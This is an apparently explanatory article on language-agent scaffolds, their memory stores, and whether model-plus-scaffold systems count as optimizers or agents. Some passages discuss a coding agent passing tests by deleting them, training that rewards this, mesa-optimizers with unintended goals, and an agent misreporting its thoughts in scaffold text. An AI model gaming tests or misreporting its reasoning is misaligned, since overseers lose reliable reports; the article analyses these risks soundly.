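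The main ablation removed the library to see what it contributed. This made little difference to the first wooden and stone tools, but iron tools took 29 rounds of prompting without the library and 21 with it. Only the full system made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. The agent was then put in a new world with an empty inventory and given four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. With the library it completed all twelve attempts, in about 18 to 21 rounds on average, and without the library it completed eleven, in about 26 to 36. A version of AutoGPT adapted for the game completed none of the twelve attempts without the library and four with it, so the skills were useful outside the scaffold that produced them.

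In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model reads the transcript and result of each failed attempt and writes a short account of what went wrong. The scaffold adds up to three of the most recent accounts to the prompt for the next attempt.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. Its lesson was that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should have gone there first. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded. With up to twelve rounds of retries, the agent solved 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while a ReAct agent that retried without lessons stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

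Shinn and colleagues tested whether writing the lesson added anything to keeping the record. On HotpotQA questions, with the relevant text supplied, it raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over giving the model a transcript of its last attempt. They also tried 50 hard programming problems in the language Rust, where the agent could write its own tests:

| Set-up | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
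| GPT-4 alone | 30 |
| Tests, no written lessons | 30 |
| Written lessons, no tests | 26 |
| Tests and written lessons | 34 |

The differences are only four problems each way, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Without tests, the model couldn't tell whether a program was already correct, and it sometimes damaged one that was. AutoGPT's instruction to criticize itself had the same weakness. Bad tests can also lower performance. On MBPP, a set of Python problems, the agent scored 77%, against 80% for GPT-4 alone, because its tests often passed faulty programs. In the WebShop online store, the lessons were unhelpful, and the researchers stopped after four rounds without improvement.

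### A scheme for comparing them

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), usually called CoALA, borrows terms from cognitive science to compare language agents. Working memory holds what the agent is currently using. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), summarizing the scheme, includes the agent's goals and recent observations here. Long-term memory can be episodic (what happened), semantic (facts about the world) or procedural (how to do things). CoALA also separates external actions, which affect or observe the outside world, from three internal ones. Retrieval reads from long-term memory, reasoning uses the model to update working memory, and learning writes to long-term memory.

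Voyager's programs fit easily under procedural memory, and saving one counts as learning. In Smallville, observations are episodic and reflections are closer to semantic memory. Producing a reflection takes all three internal actions, because the scaffold retrieves the evidence, the model reasons about it, and the scaffold stores the conclusion. A Smallville plan is harder to classify because it sits in long-term storage beside the observations but guides the character only when the scaffold brings it into working memory. Reflexion's lessons are also hard to classify. Shinn and colleagues call the memory that holds them episodic, though "look for the lamp first" is advice more than a record of an event.

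The scheme includes little about how entries should change over time. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticizes it for treating facts and experiences alike once they are in long-term memory. The paper argues that a fact should stay until a newer one replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it turns into a lasting habit. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) find the word "memory" too vague because it can mean a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the text now in the prompt or a library of programs. They suggest asking what triggers each store's use and whether its contents change what the agent does later, so storing text is not enough by their standard.

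### Memory in 2026

These three systems were built around 2023 models, and context windows have grown since. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) explains why agents still need separate memories. The model has to reprocess its whole window on every call, it often misses facts in the middle of a long text, and a long-running agent will eventually fill any window.

Many scaffolds search memory only once per user message, at the start. Looking something up in a database over the network can take a tenth of a second or more, so twenty lookups can add two seconds or more. Khan and Lipizzi put the memory store inside the agent's own program, where a lookup takes about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the scaffold can do one at every step.

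One experiment tested how slow memory lookups affect an agent sorting 24 security alerts in four batches of six. Twelve of the alerts repeated earlier ones in different words, and the model saw only the last four exchanges. Whenever the model decided to investigate an alert, ordinary code searched a stored record of past investigations and blocked any the agent had already done. Lookups could take at most 100 milliseconds per batch, and the researchers added a delay of varying length to each one. With no delay, the agent repeated none of the 12 investigations. At 30 milliseconds per lookup it repeated about 4, and at 110 milliseconds, when even one lookup exceeded the limit, it repeated 7.2 on average. Both models tested, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, showed this pattern.

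Much of that result follows from the allowance the researchers chose. The more informative comparison is with a scaffold that put the store's contents into the prompt once, at the start of each batch. It let through only about half a duplicate on average, which was not statistically significantly different from checking at every step. A list made at the start can't include anything done later in the batch, so checking at every step should matter more when an agent does many things between user messages, but this experiment doesn't establish that. Khan also developed the store they tested, so an independent replication would be useful.

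Other recent agents manage their own memories in ordinary files. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* gives the CLAUDE.md files of coding agents as an example. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) tested this approach on writing tasks. As its prompt instructs, the model checks a memory folder before it writes, listing the file names and opening any that look relevant. After receiving feedback, it adds general advice to a new or existing file. For example, it turns a comment that the second paragraph lacked a certain kind of imagery into a principle about using that imagery.

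Another model scored each text against detailed criteria that the writer never saw. Over sequences of three related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro started at their ordinary level. After two rounds of feedback, they matched or beat a method that used more computation, in which the model criticized and rewrote every text. In a mixed sequence of twelve tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with memory and feedback and 0.52 without either. The comparison removed both at once, so it doesn't measure how much the files added beyond the feedback. The model also relies on file names to find lessons, which Gallego expects to become difficult with thousands of files.

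### What a summary loses

A scaffold can also have the model summarize a long history to make it fit, instead of choosing entries from it. But the model usually has to write the summary before the next question is known. When the Smallville researchers summarized all of Isabella's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, she talked blandly about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When the scaffold instead retrieved memories that matched the question, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning the Valentine's party. The summary had left out these details, although they were in her record.

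Condensing an agent's records can work well when the next task is predictable, because it is fairly clear which details will matter. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested agents trained to improve over repeated attempts at a game. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, agents scored 56.4 when they kept only written reflections on earlier attempts and 34.8 when they kept only the full records. Agents that kept both scored 55.9, so adding the full records to the reflections did not help.

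A summary can also preserve a mistake while discarding the evidence against it. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that stored reflections sped up training in its main example, but warns that inaccurate early reflections can persist and make recovery harder. Smallville's reflections kept pointers to the observations behind them, so someone could check them.

A summary needn't lose anything if the model is told exactly what to keep. Khan and Lipizzi gave an agent five travel requirements and told it to restate all of them at the end of every reply. It kept all five in every run, even over 25 turns of conversation. But they had told it which facts mattered, and there were only five. Restating them also made the longer conversations 23% to 58% more expensive than having no memory, depending on the model.

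### Stored but never retrieved

Khan and Lipizzi used the same five requirements, which included a vegetarian diet and a problem with heights, to test a searchable memory. The user stated them early in a six-turn conversation and later asked for the list, but the model could see only the last four messages. Without a memory, four GPT-5-class models recalled none of the requirements in any run, even when the researchers told them how little they could see. With tools for saving and recalling facts, each model recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 of them on average.

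The store held every fact that the agents failed to report. Because an agent couldn't see what it had saved earlier, it saved the same requirement again in new words, up to four times. When the user asked for the list, the agent searched once, and the search returned at most eight entries. Duplicates took up some of those places, so some requirements never reached the model. When the researchers had the scaffold silently skip near-duplicates, 18 of 20 new runs were perfect.

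The same thing had happened in Smallville. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy for mayor, but when asked about the election he said he hadn't been following it closely. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The scaffold had retrieved the memory of their arrangement but not the memory of hearing about the party. Four characters who missed the party said afterwards that they were interested in going, but they hadn't included it in their plans for the day. This would happen if the scaffold retrieved the invitation when someone asked about the party, but not when it had the model write the day's plan.

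The prompt can include more than the file contains, and the model also adds knowledge from its training. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training and not from anything she had seen in the village.

After each of Khan and Lipizzi's first 20 runs with memory, the agent's store contained all five requirements, but 12 of the 20 answers left out at least one. Finding out which requirements reached the model would require a log of the prompts and search results.

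## Whether the composite is an optimizer

Researchers use the word "optimizer" in several senses, and the same language agent can qualify under one but not another. Suppose five of a program's automated tests fail, and someone asks a coding agent to make all the tests pass.

The agent could take three forms. In a single call, the model receives the code and the error messages and returns one patch, a set of edits meant to make all five repairs. The scaffold applies the patch and stops. In a plain loop, the model attempts one repair per turn, and the scaffold runs the tests and adds the results to the next prompt. In a loop with explicit search, the scaffold prompts the model for several alternative edits on each turn, tries each on a separate copy of the program, and keeps the copy that passes the most tests.

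### Reaching a target despite disturbances

In 2020, Alex Flint, who writes on AI safety, defined optimizing systems entirely by their behaviour. An optimizing system tends to move into a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a valley qualifies only weakly, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push but a fence across the slope would stop it. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back any that spills.

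For the coding agent, the target set contains every version of the program that passes the test suite. Many versions pass, but they are a tiny fraction of those someone could write. The basin contains the broken programs the agent can repair, and a disturbance might be a colleague's edit that breaks something while the agent is working.

Assume that each attempt to repair a test succeeds with probability 0.7. A single call that attempts each repair once fixes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The plain loop can return to any test that still fails, so in ten turns it needs only five successes:

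```
P(at least 5 successes in 10) = sum over k = 5..10 of C(10,k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(10−k) ≈ 0.95
```

Part of the improvement comes from making more attempts. If the model attempted every repair twice without seeing results, each test would pass with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and all five would pass with probability 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62. Feedback accounts for the rest, because the loop doesn't spend turns on tests that already pass.

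Suppose the colleague's edit breaks two more tests after turn five. The loop then needs seven successes in total, which it gets within ten turns about 65% of the time and almost always within twenty. The single call has already finished, so it can't respond to the edit.

| Set-up | Success, no disturbance | Success, two more tests broken |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each repair, no feedback | 0.17 | 0 |
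| Two attempts at each repair, no feedback | 0.62 | 0 |
| Ten turns with feedback | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Twenty turns with feedback | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The figures in the last column assume that the loop keeps checking the suite even after all the tests pass. In about 17% of runs, it will have repaired the original five tests by turn five. A loop that stops as soon as everything passes would miss the damage in those runs and, like the single call, could not recover from it. Its chance of success over ten turns would fall from 0.65 to about 0.49.

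All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, that every test is equally hard and that a failed attempt does no harm. Real repairs violate all three assumptions. If the model cannot fix one of the tests at all, no number of turns will help, so the broken program lies outside the basin. If the model breaks tests about as often as it fixes them, the number of failures fluctuates without settling. The loop therefore lets the system respond to damage, but how much damage the system can recover from depends heavily on the model.

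The target set may also be larger than the user intended. If the agent can edit the test files, a program with its tests deleted also passes the suite. A loop that ends up with such a program is still an optimizing system under Flint's definition, which doesn't depend on whether anyone wanted that result.

### Why the definition doesn't locate the agency

Flint chose not to divide such systems into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A growing tree recovers from lost branches, but no single part of the tree is responsible. He thought asking which part does the optimizing was often like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment.

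One way to fill the gap is to call an object goal-directed if adding it to some environment turns the whole into an optimizing system. A robot that moves balls to the bottom of valleys qualifies, because with its help the balls get past fences. For language agents, this definition counts too many parts as goal-directed. A machine with the scaffold, the tests and the broken program but no model leaves the program broken. Adding the model starts the repairs, so the model counts as goal-directed. But a machine with the model and no scaffold also leaves the program broken, and adding the scaffold starts the repairs, so the scaffold counts as goal-directed too. The same argument applies to the code that runs the tests.

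Flint also proposed looking at how a system responds to damage in different places. This test separates the agent from the program it is working on, because the loop repairs damage to the program but stops working if someone corrupts the model's weights or the scaffold's code. It doesn't separate the model from the scaffold, since damage to either stops the loop.

The text store falls in between. If someone deletes a note about the date function, the agent may rediscover the fact and write it down again, as it would repair a broken test. But if someone rewrites the goal, the agent may work just as steadily toward the new one. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change to it can give it a different target set. A coding agent is highly retargetable, because changing one expected value in one test is enough. A ball in a valley isn't, because someone would have to reshape the valley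 to change where the ball ends up.

### Searching for a solution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer more strictly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, whatever its behaviour. A bottle cap, one of the paper's examples, holds water in but is not an optimizer, because it was a person who searched for a design that would do so.

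Under this definition, a reliable plain loop isn't automatically an optimizer. The model might make each repair by applying a learned rule of thumb, such as changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" when a count comes out one short. The loop would then get the test suite to pass even though the model never compared alternatives.

A search could take place in the forward pass, in the chain of thought or in the scaffold. To search within a single forward pass, the network would have to represent several possible edits, estimate their effects on the tests and use the estimates to choose the next token. This is possible in principle. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a network with a tree search built into it, and suggest that training could produce something similar in a network not designed that way. But a good patch is weak evidence of such a search, since rules of thumb could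 equally well produce one. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was hard to determine whether any given model was an optimizer, because researchers had a limited understanding of the insides of networks and no precise general definition of an optimizer.

A search in the chain of thought would be much easier to see. The model might write that converting the dates on input would fix three tests but break the export function, that converting them on output would fix all five, and that it will therefore convert them on output. The candidates, the scores and the objective are all written in English. The 2019 definition predates this practice, and how it applies depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The network and its growing text together carry out a search, while each forward pass may only be continuing the text. This also counts as a search only if the comparison affected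 the choice. If the model would have converted the dates on output anyway, its reasoning describes a search that did not happen.

When the scaffold does the search, the composite is clearly an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. In the loop with explicit search, the model generates the candidates, the test runner scores them, and a line of code keeps the one that passes the most tests, so the objective can be read in the source code.

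### Why a hand-written search is not a mesa-optimizer

The term *mesa-optimizer* has a narrower meaning than *optimizer*. Training searches the possible settings of a network's weights for ones that score well on a training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this training process the base optimizer. If it produces a network that carries out a search of its own, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The programmers choose the training objective but not the objective of the network's own search, so the two can differ. In one of their examples, developers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same in either case.

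A programmer wrote the search in the coding agent's scaffold, so that search isn't a mesa-optimizer. Training shaped the proposed edits but not the procedure that compares them. The best chess and Go systems of 2019 similarly used learned judgments about moves inside a hand-coded tree search. The distinction matters for safety because the programmer can inspect and change the scaffold's objective, which is to maximize the number of passing tests. The model that proposes the edits could still be a mesa-optimizer, running its own search with a different objective.

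Whether the composite counts as a mesa-optimizer also depends on the scaffold's origin, because the term refers partly to how a system came about. If an automatic process generated thousands of scaffolds, kept those that did well on coding tasks and ended up with one that searched, then the search would be the product of another search, like a mesa-optimizer. The verdict would be different if a programmer had written the same code.

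Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training would favour a network that searches. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose that training supplies P bits and the network will face N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits, and training has to spread the remainder over all N situations. The optimization that each situation receives is then:

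```
(P − f(x)) / N + x
```

Training's contribution is divided by N, so it shrinks as the number of kinds of situation grows, while the network's own search applies in full to whichever situation it faces. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², then with two kinds of situation the best value of x is 1, which raises the total only from 5,000 bits to 5,000.5. With a hundred kinds, the best value is 50, which raises the total from 100 bits to 125. Programming tasks are extremely varied, and under this model that favours a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable simplifications, and they chose to present theoretical considerations instead of examples.

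A scaffold could make the model inside it more or less likely to become an optimizer itself (a mesa-optimizer). "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests that a network would be more likely to become one if it could save and recall intermediate results, because it would have more time to finish a computation. The paper was discussing recurrent networks, which pass information from one step to the next, but a scaffold that stores notes does something similar. The paper also suggests that a hand-coded search would reduce the network's need to learn one. If developers train a model inside a scaffold that already generates and scores alternatives, the model may face less pressure to do so itself.

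### Direct and amortized, selection and control

Beren Millidge, who compared scaffolded models to computers, distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer works out a good answer to each particular problem, usually by search. An amortized optimizer has learned from many solved problems how to go straight from a problem to a plausible answer. It is called amortized because the heavy computation happens during training and its results are reused on many later problems.

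Direct optimization is close to Hubinger and colleagues' search, but Millidge also names the alternative, amortized optimization. As far as anyone can tell from outside, a single call to the model is largely amortized. The model can produce a good patch in seconds because its training covered many bugs, and it does worse on bugs unlike any of them. The explicit search combines the two approaches by directly comparing amortized proposals. The comparison can compensate for some poor proposals, but only if at least one proposal is good.

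Under the earlier assumptions, at least one of four alternative edits for the same test would succeed with probability 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 0.99. Five rounds of this would repair all five tests about 96% of the time, compared with 17% for five turns of the plain loop. But the search uses 20 model calls, and a plain loop with 20 turns would fail only about once in a hundred thousand runs. Under these assumptions, explicit search reduces the number of rounds but not the number of calls. It becomes more useful when a bad edit does lasting damage, because the scaffold can discard a failed copy before the damage reaches the real program.

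The AI safety writer Abram Demski drew a related distinction between selection and control. A system doing selection can try or evaluate many options and then keep the best. In control, the system has only one course of events, and each action changes the situation in which it must take the next. A chess program that examines a million lines of play before it moves is selecting, while a thermostat is controlling, because it can't heat the house in several different ways and then keep the best result.

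The plain loop mostly controls, making an edit, observing the result and continuing from there. The search loop selects within each turn and controls from one turn to the next. Software makes it unusually easy to turn one kind of loop into the other, because programs are easy to copy and an edit can be undone with one command. An agent that negotiates by email can draft ten messages and choose one, but it can't send all ten and keep the reply it likes best. It has to predict the replies, so it relies on the model's judgment, whereas a coding agent can run tests.

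### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Neither the behavioural definition nor the search definition requires that the system act as it does *because of* what its actions bring about. Kenton and colleagues make this the test of agency. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water completely, but it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider. Their proposal is one way to make precise the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it is useful to understand an agent's behaviour as aiming at something.

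Their introductory example is a mouse on a strip of three squares, starting in the middle. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right and 0.3 if it heads left. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. Once the mouse has had a chance to learn this, it heads left. It should also head left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slips the opposite way.

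The method then separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter fixes whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where it ends up, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, with enough such experiments and under some strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally, their algorithm correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. They suggest the method would be most practical where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. A coding agent in a test environment meets that condition well.

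One way to apply the test to the plain loop is to change what an edit does. Suppose one of the program's files is now generated from a template whenever the tests run, which erases any direct edit to the file. A good agent edits the file, sees the same failure, finds that its change is gone and edits the template instead. The model's weights stay the same, but the loop adapts to the new effects of its actions because the test results enter the transcript. The AutoGPT-era agents that repeated a failed command for fifty turns would fail the same test. Whether a loop passes therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the kind of change.

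A second experiment would check whether the loop adapts its edits in order to pass the tests. Suppose the tests are running on an old backup, so the agent's edits can't affect the results, and the agent can discover this. A system that aims at a passing suite should stop tailoring its edits to the error messages and try to fix the configuration. If it keeps producing neat patches, it may just be continuing a text that looks like a debugging session. When the tests work normally, the two kinds of system can produce final programs that look equally good.

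The verdict on the single call is less clear. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement-learning policy is generally not an agent, because its weights no longer change and it would behave differently only if someone retrained it. They treat a thermostat the same way, because it would keep switching on the heater when the room got cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. A language model's weights are frozen too, and a call whose prompt leaves out the template will edit the wrong file.

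But if the prompt mentions the template, the same frozen model may edit the right one. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people usually adapt when someone tells them about such a change. Unlike a thermostat, a language model can also be told in ordinary language. Whether its response counts as adapting depends on what we mean by its policy, because its mapping from prompts to outputs hasn't changed, but its handling of this particular program has.

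### Applying the test to training

Kenton and colleagues draw a different conclusion about the process that creates a system. If the designers of the thermostat had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. Likewise, they count reinforcement learning as an agent even when the policy it produces is not one, because the process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects during training.

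This applies to models trained to work in a loop. If developers reward a model when a test suite passes, training reinforces whatever makes the suite pass. In an environment where deleting a test earned the same reward as repairing the program, training could produce a model that deletes tests. Nobody would have to write that goal in a file, and the finished model might keep deleting tests where doing so no longer helped.

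Pretraining is different because it rewards the network for matching existing text, not for the effects of its outputs. Pretraining can pass the causal test for prediction error while failing it for events in the world. This supports the older view that base models were not agents, but only until someone adds a loop around the model or trains it on the consequences of its outputs.

The test can still give more than one answer about how many agents a system contains. Kenton and colleagues discuss actor-critic learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor adapts to the critic's predictions, and the critic adapts to the rewards that follow, so a detailed causal diagram shows two agents with different goals. A coarser diagram that leaves out the predictions shows one agent seeking reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both diagrams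 as accurate. Treating only the critic as an agent would be a mistake, because its goal is just to predict well, and one would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence anything.

Many scaffolds have a similar structure, in which one model call proposes an edit and another judges it. The two calls together may easily pass the causal test, even though neither may appear to steer the program when examined alone.

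### Fifteen models in the same search

When a search is written into a scaffold, the model supplies the candidates. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of model changes the outcome by running 15 language models in the same evolutionary search on eight tasks. The tasks included finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving the wording of prompts, finding equations that fit data, and writing rules for packing items into as few bins as possible.

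For each task, every model started from the same pool of candidate solutions. The scaffold selected a few "parents" from the best fifth of the pool and prompted the model with them and their scores to produce something better. Ordinary code then scored the new candidates, added them to the pool and discarded the weakest once the pool was full. Each run lasted 30 generations, and the researchers ran everything twice. The scaffold always kept its best candidate, so the best score could never fall, however bad the model's suggestions were.

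The table gives average scores for six of the models, on a scale where 100 is best. "Without the search" means the best of twelve answers that the model gave with no parents or feedback.

| Model | Without the search | After 30 generations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 75.3 |
| Mistral 24B Instruct | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 34.7 | 70.0 |
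| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.0 | 59.3 |

Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model, did better with the search than GPT-4o did without it, though the comparison was unfair because the search used far more calls and started from existing solutions. Comparing models within the same loop is more informative. Models that did better on their own usually did better in the search, but the best final average came from Mistral 24B Instruct, a mid-sized model, even though about seven others roughly matched or beat it at the start. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first generation but finished behind several others.

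Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the difference by how the models searched. On the 60-city routes, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B Instruct did about equally well on their own. In the search, Gemini's routes improved steadily and became more alike, while Mistral's stayed varied without getting much better. Across all the models, the novelty of a model's suggestions didn't predict its final score. Novel suggestions helped only when the search was already concentrated in one region. The successful models more often made small improvements to the parent solutions they were given, a pattern the researchers call local refinement.

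In a statistical model, each system's unaided performance and the typical size of its changes together explained about 20% of the variation in final scores. Adding the rate of local refinement raised this to about 37%, and the effect of unaided performance was no longer statistically significant. However, a search that improves on its best candidates more often tends to finish with better ones, so the refinement rate partly measures success rather than explaining it.

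The researchers also varied the refinement rate directly. They paired models that had similar unaided performance but differed in how well they refined solutions, then let the poorer refiner produce a growing share of the candidates. Results on the 60-city routes and one of the bin-packing tasks got steadily worse. The effect on prompt-writing was weaker and less consistent. This is better evidence that the model's way of searching matters, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping models may change other things as well.

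They describe refinement as a property of the whole system, including the prompt and sampling settings, rather than of the model alone. Their experiment gives the strongest support for the model's contribution, since different models searched quite differently with the same scaffold. Because every run used a language model to propose candidates, the results can't show how well the loop would have done with random changes. The models are also several generations old, so their ranking has little bearing on current ones, some of which may have learned search habits in training.

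For the coding agent, the experiment shows why an easy-to-read scaffold objective matters little if the model rarely proposes a better edit. The search would still be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but a very weak one.

| Definition | Single model call | Plain loop | Loop with explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flint's optimizing system | No. It can't respond to damage after it finishes. | Yes, for damage it can repair, while it keeps checking the tests. | Yes, on the same conditions. |
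| Search optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Unknown for the forward pass; arguable if it compares options in writing. | Not because of the loop. It depends on whether the model searches. | Yes. The scaffold compares candidates by the number of passing tests. |
| Mesa-optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Possible, but the patch can't settle it. | The loop is not one; the model inside might be. | The hand-written search is not one; the model inside might be. |
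| Direct or amortized (Millidge) | Largely amortized, as far as outsiders can tell. | Amortized attempts, corrected by feedback. | Direct comparison of amortized proposals. |
| Selection or control (Demski) | Neither, unless the model compares options before answering. | Mostly control. | Selection within a turn, control between turns. |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | No, if the policy is the fixed weights; arguably yes, if the prompt describes the change. | Yes, when the results reveal the change and the model responds to it. | Yes, when the scores reflect the change and some candidate suits it. |

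## How much comes from the scaffold and how much from the model

In 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, asked where agency could come from when someone builds an agent-like system out of language models that are not agents. He named three possible sources, which can combine.

One source of agency is imitation. A model's training text is full of agents, so if a prompt sets up a story about a general planning a campaign, the model predicts what the general would do next. A scaffold that carried out the predicted orders would act somewhat like the general. A second source is selection by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of task. If pursuing goals helps with the task, developers may end up with a model that pursues goals, even if they didn't intend to. The third source is explicit scaffolding, in which a programmer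 writes code that puts a goal in the prompt, asks for a plan and turns each step of the plan into a new prompt.

Cotton-Barratt considered imitation mostly a side issue, because he didn't expect it to produce especially competent agents unless people tried hard. He may have dismissed it too quickly, since the training text also describes many capable and ruthless people. Selection, the usual account of how a mesa-optimizer arises, worried him much more, because developers would probably not understand the goals of whatever they had selected. He preferred scaffolding because the goals and subgoals would be sentences that people could read and change. But if training had already produced an agent with its own goals, that agent might have a reason to misreport its thoughts in that text.

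He therefore advised developers to fine-tune models to answer limited requests truthfully and helpfully, not to be effective at large tasks in the world. He was also wary of automatically testing many scaffolds on one fixed task, because the winning scaffold might pursue a goal that did not appear in any of its messages.

Cotton-Barratt also asked whether this approach would survive competition. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", methods that build in human knowledge help at first but eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. Training the model and scaffold together, end to end, would be one such method, and it might cause the messages inside the system to drift away from ordinary English. He thought this worry had some force but didn't doom the approach, because developers could restrict the search to readable scaffolds or accept some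 loss of efficiency to keep them readable. *HarnessForge* (2026) describes a system that improves the scaffold and the model's weights together, which is close to what he had in mind.

### Changing one part at a time

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) divides a research agent into a model and a scaffold, and notes that the same scaffold can run with Claude Opus or GPT-5. Researchers can therefore change either part while keeping the other fixed. This isolates the effect of the part they change, but only in combination with the part they keep.

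Testing every combination of model and scaffold makes the limitation obvious. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested each of two models in each of two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. One scaffold, AdaEvolve, runs an evolutionary search and uses the model to write the candidate programs. The other, ReASearch, lets the model decide how to search. The figures are percentages of test cases solved.

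| Scaffold | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| ReASearch | 11.7 | 50.0 |

Moving from AdaEvolve to ReASearch adds 6.7 points with GPT-5 and 37.5 points with Sonnet. Changing the model adds 7.5 points in AdaEvolve and 38.3 in ReASearch. If we start from GPT-5 in AdaEvolve and add up the two separate improvements, we get 14.2 points, but making both changes at once adds 45. The difference is the interaction:

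```
50.0 − 11.7 − 12.5 + 5.0 = 30.8
```

These 30.8 points appear only when the better model and the better scaffold are used together, so there is no fact about which of them produced the gain. Averaging over the two orders of making the changes would give the scaffold 22.1 points and the model 22.9, but only by splitting the 30.8 points equally, which is a convention. Using ratios doesn't remove the problem either, because the scaffold's effect still depends on the model. ReASearch multiplies GPT-5's score by 2.3 and Sonnet's by 4.

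A scaffold can help one model and hurt another. On a task of scheduling transactions in a computer system, the ReASearch scaffold raised GPT-5's score from 3,636 to 4,237 but lowered Sonnet's from 4,292 to 4,032. Someone who tested only one model would get the wrong idea about the other. Each score is an average of only three runs, so Sonnet's smaller change could be noise.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

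A recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, scores players by how many actions they need compared with a human baseline. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the games. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50%.

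On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
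| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, where scores are so close to 100% that there is little room for a larger difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It is hard to tell whether the odd dip at low effort is more than chance, because ARC Prize reports single runs instead of averages.

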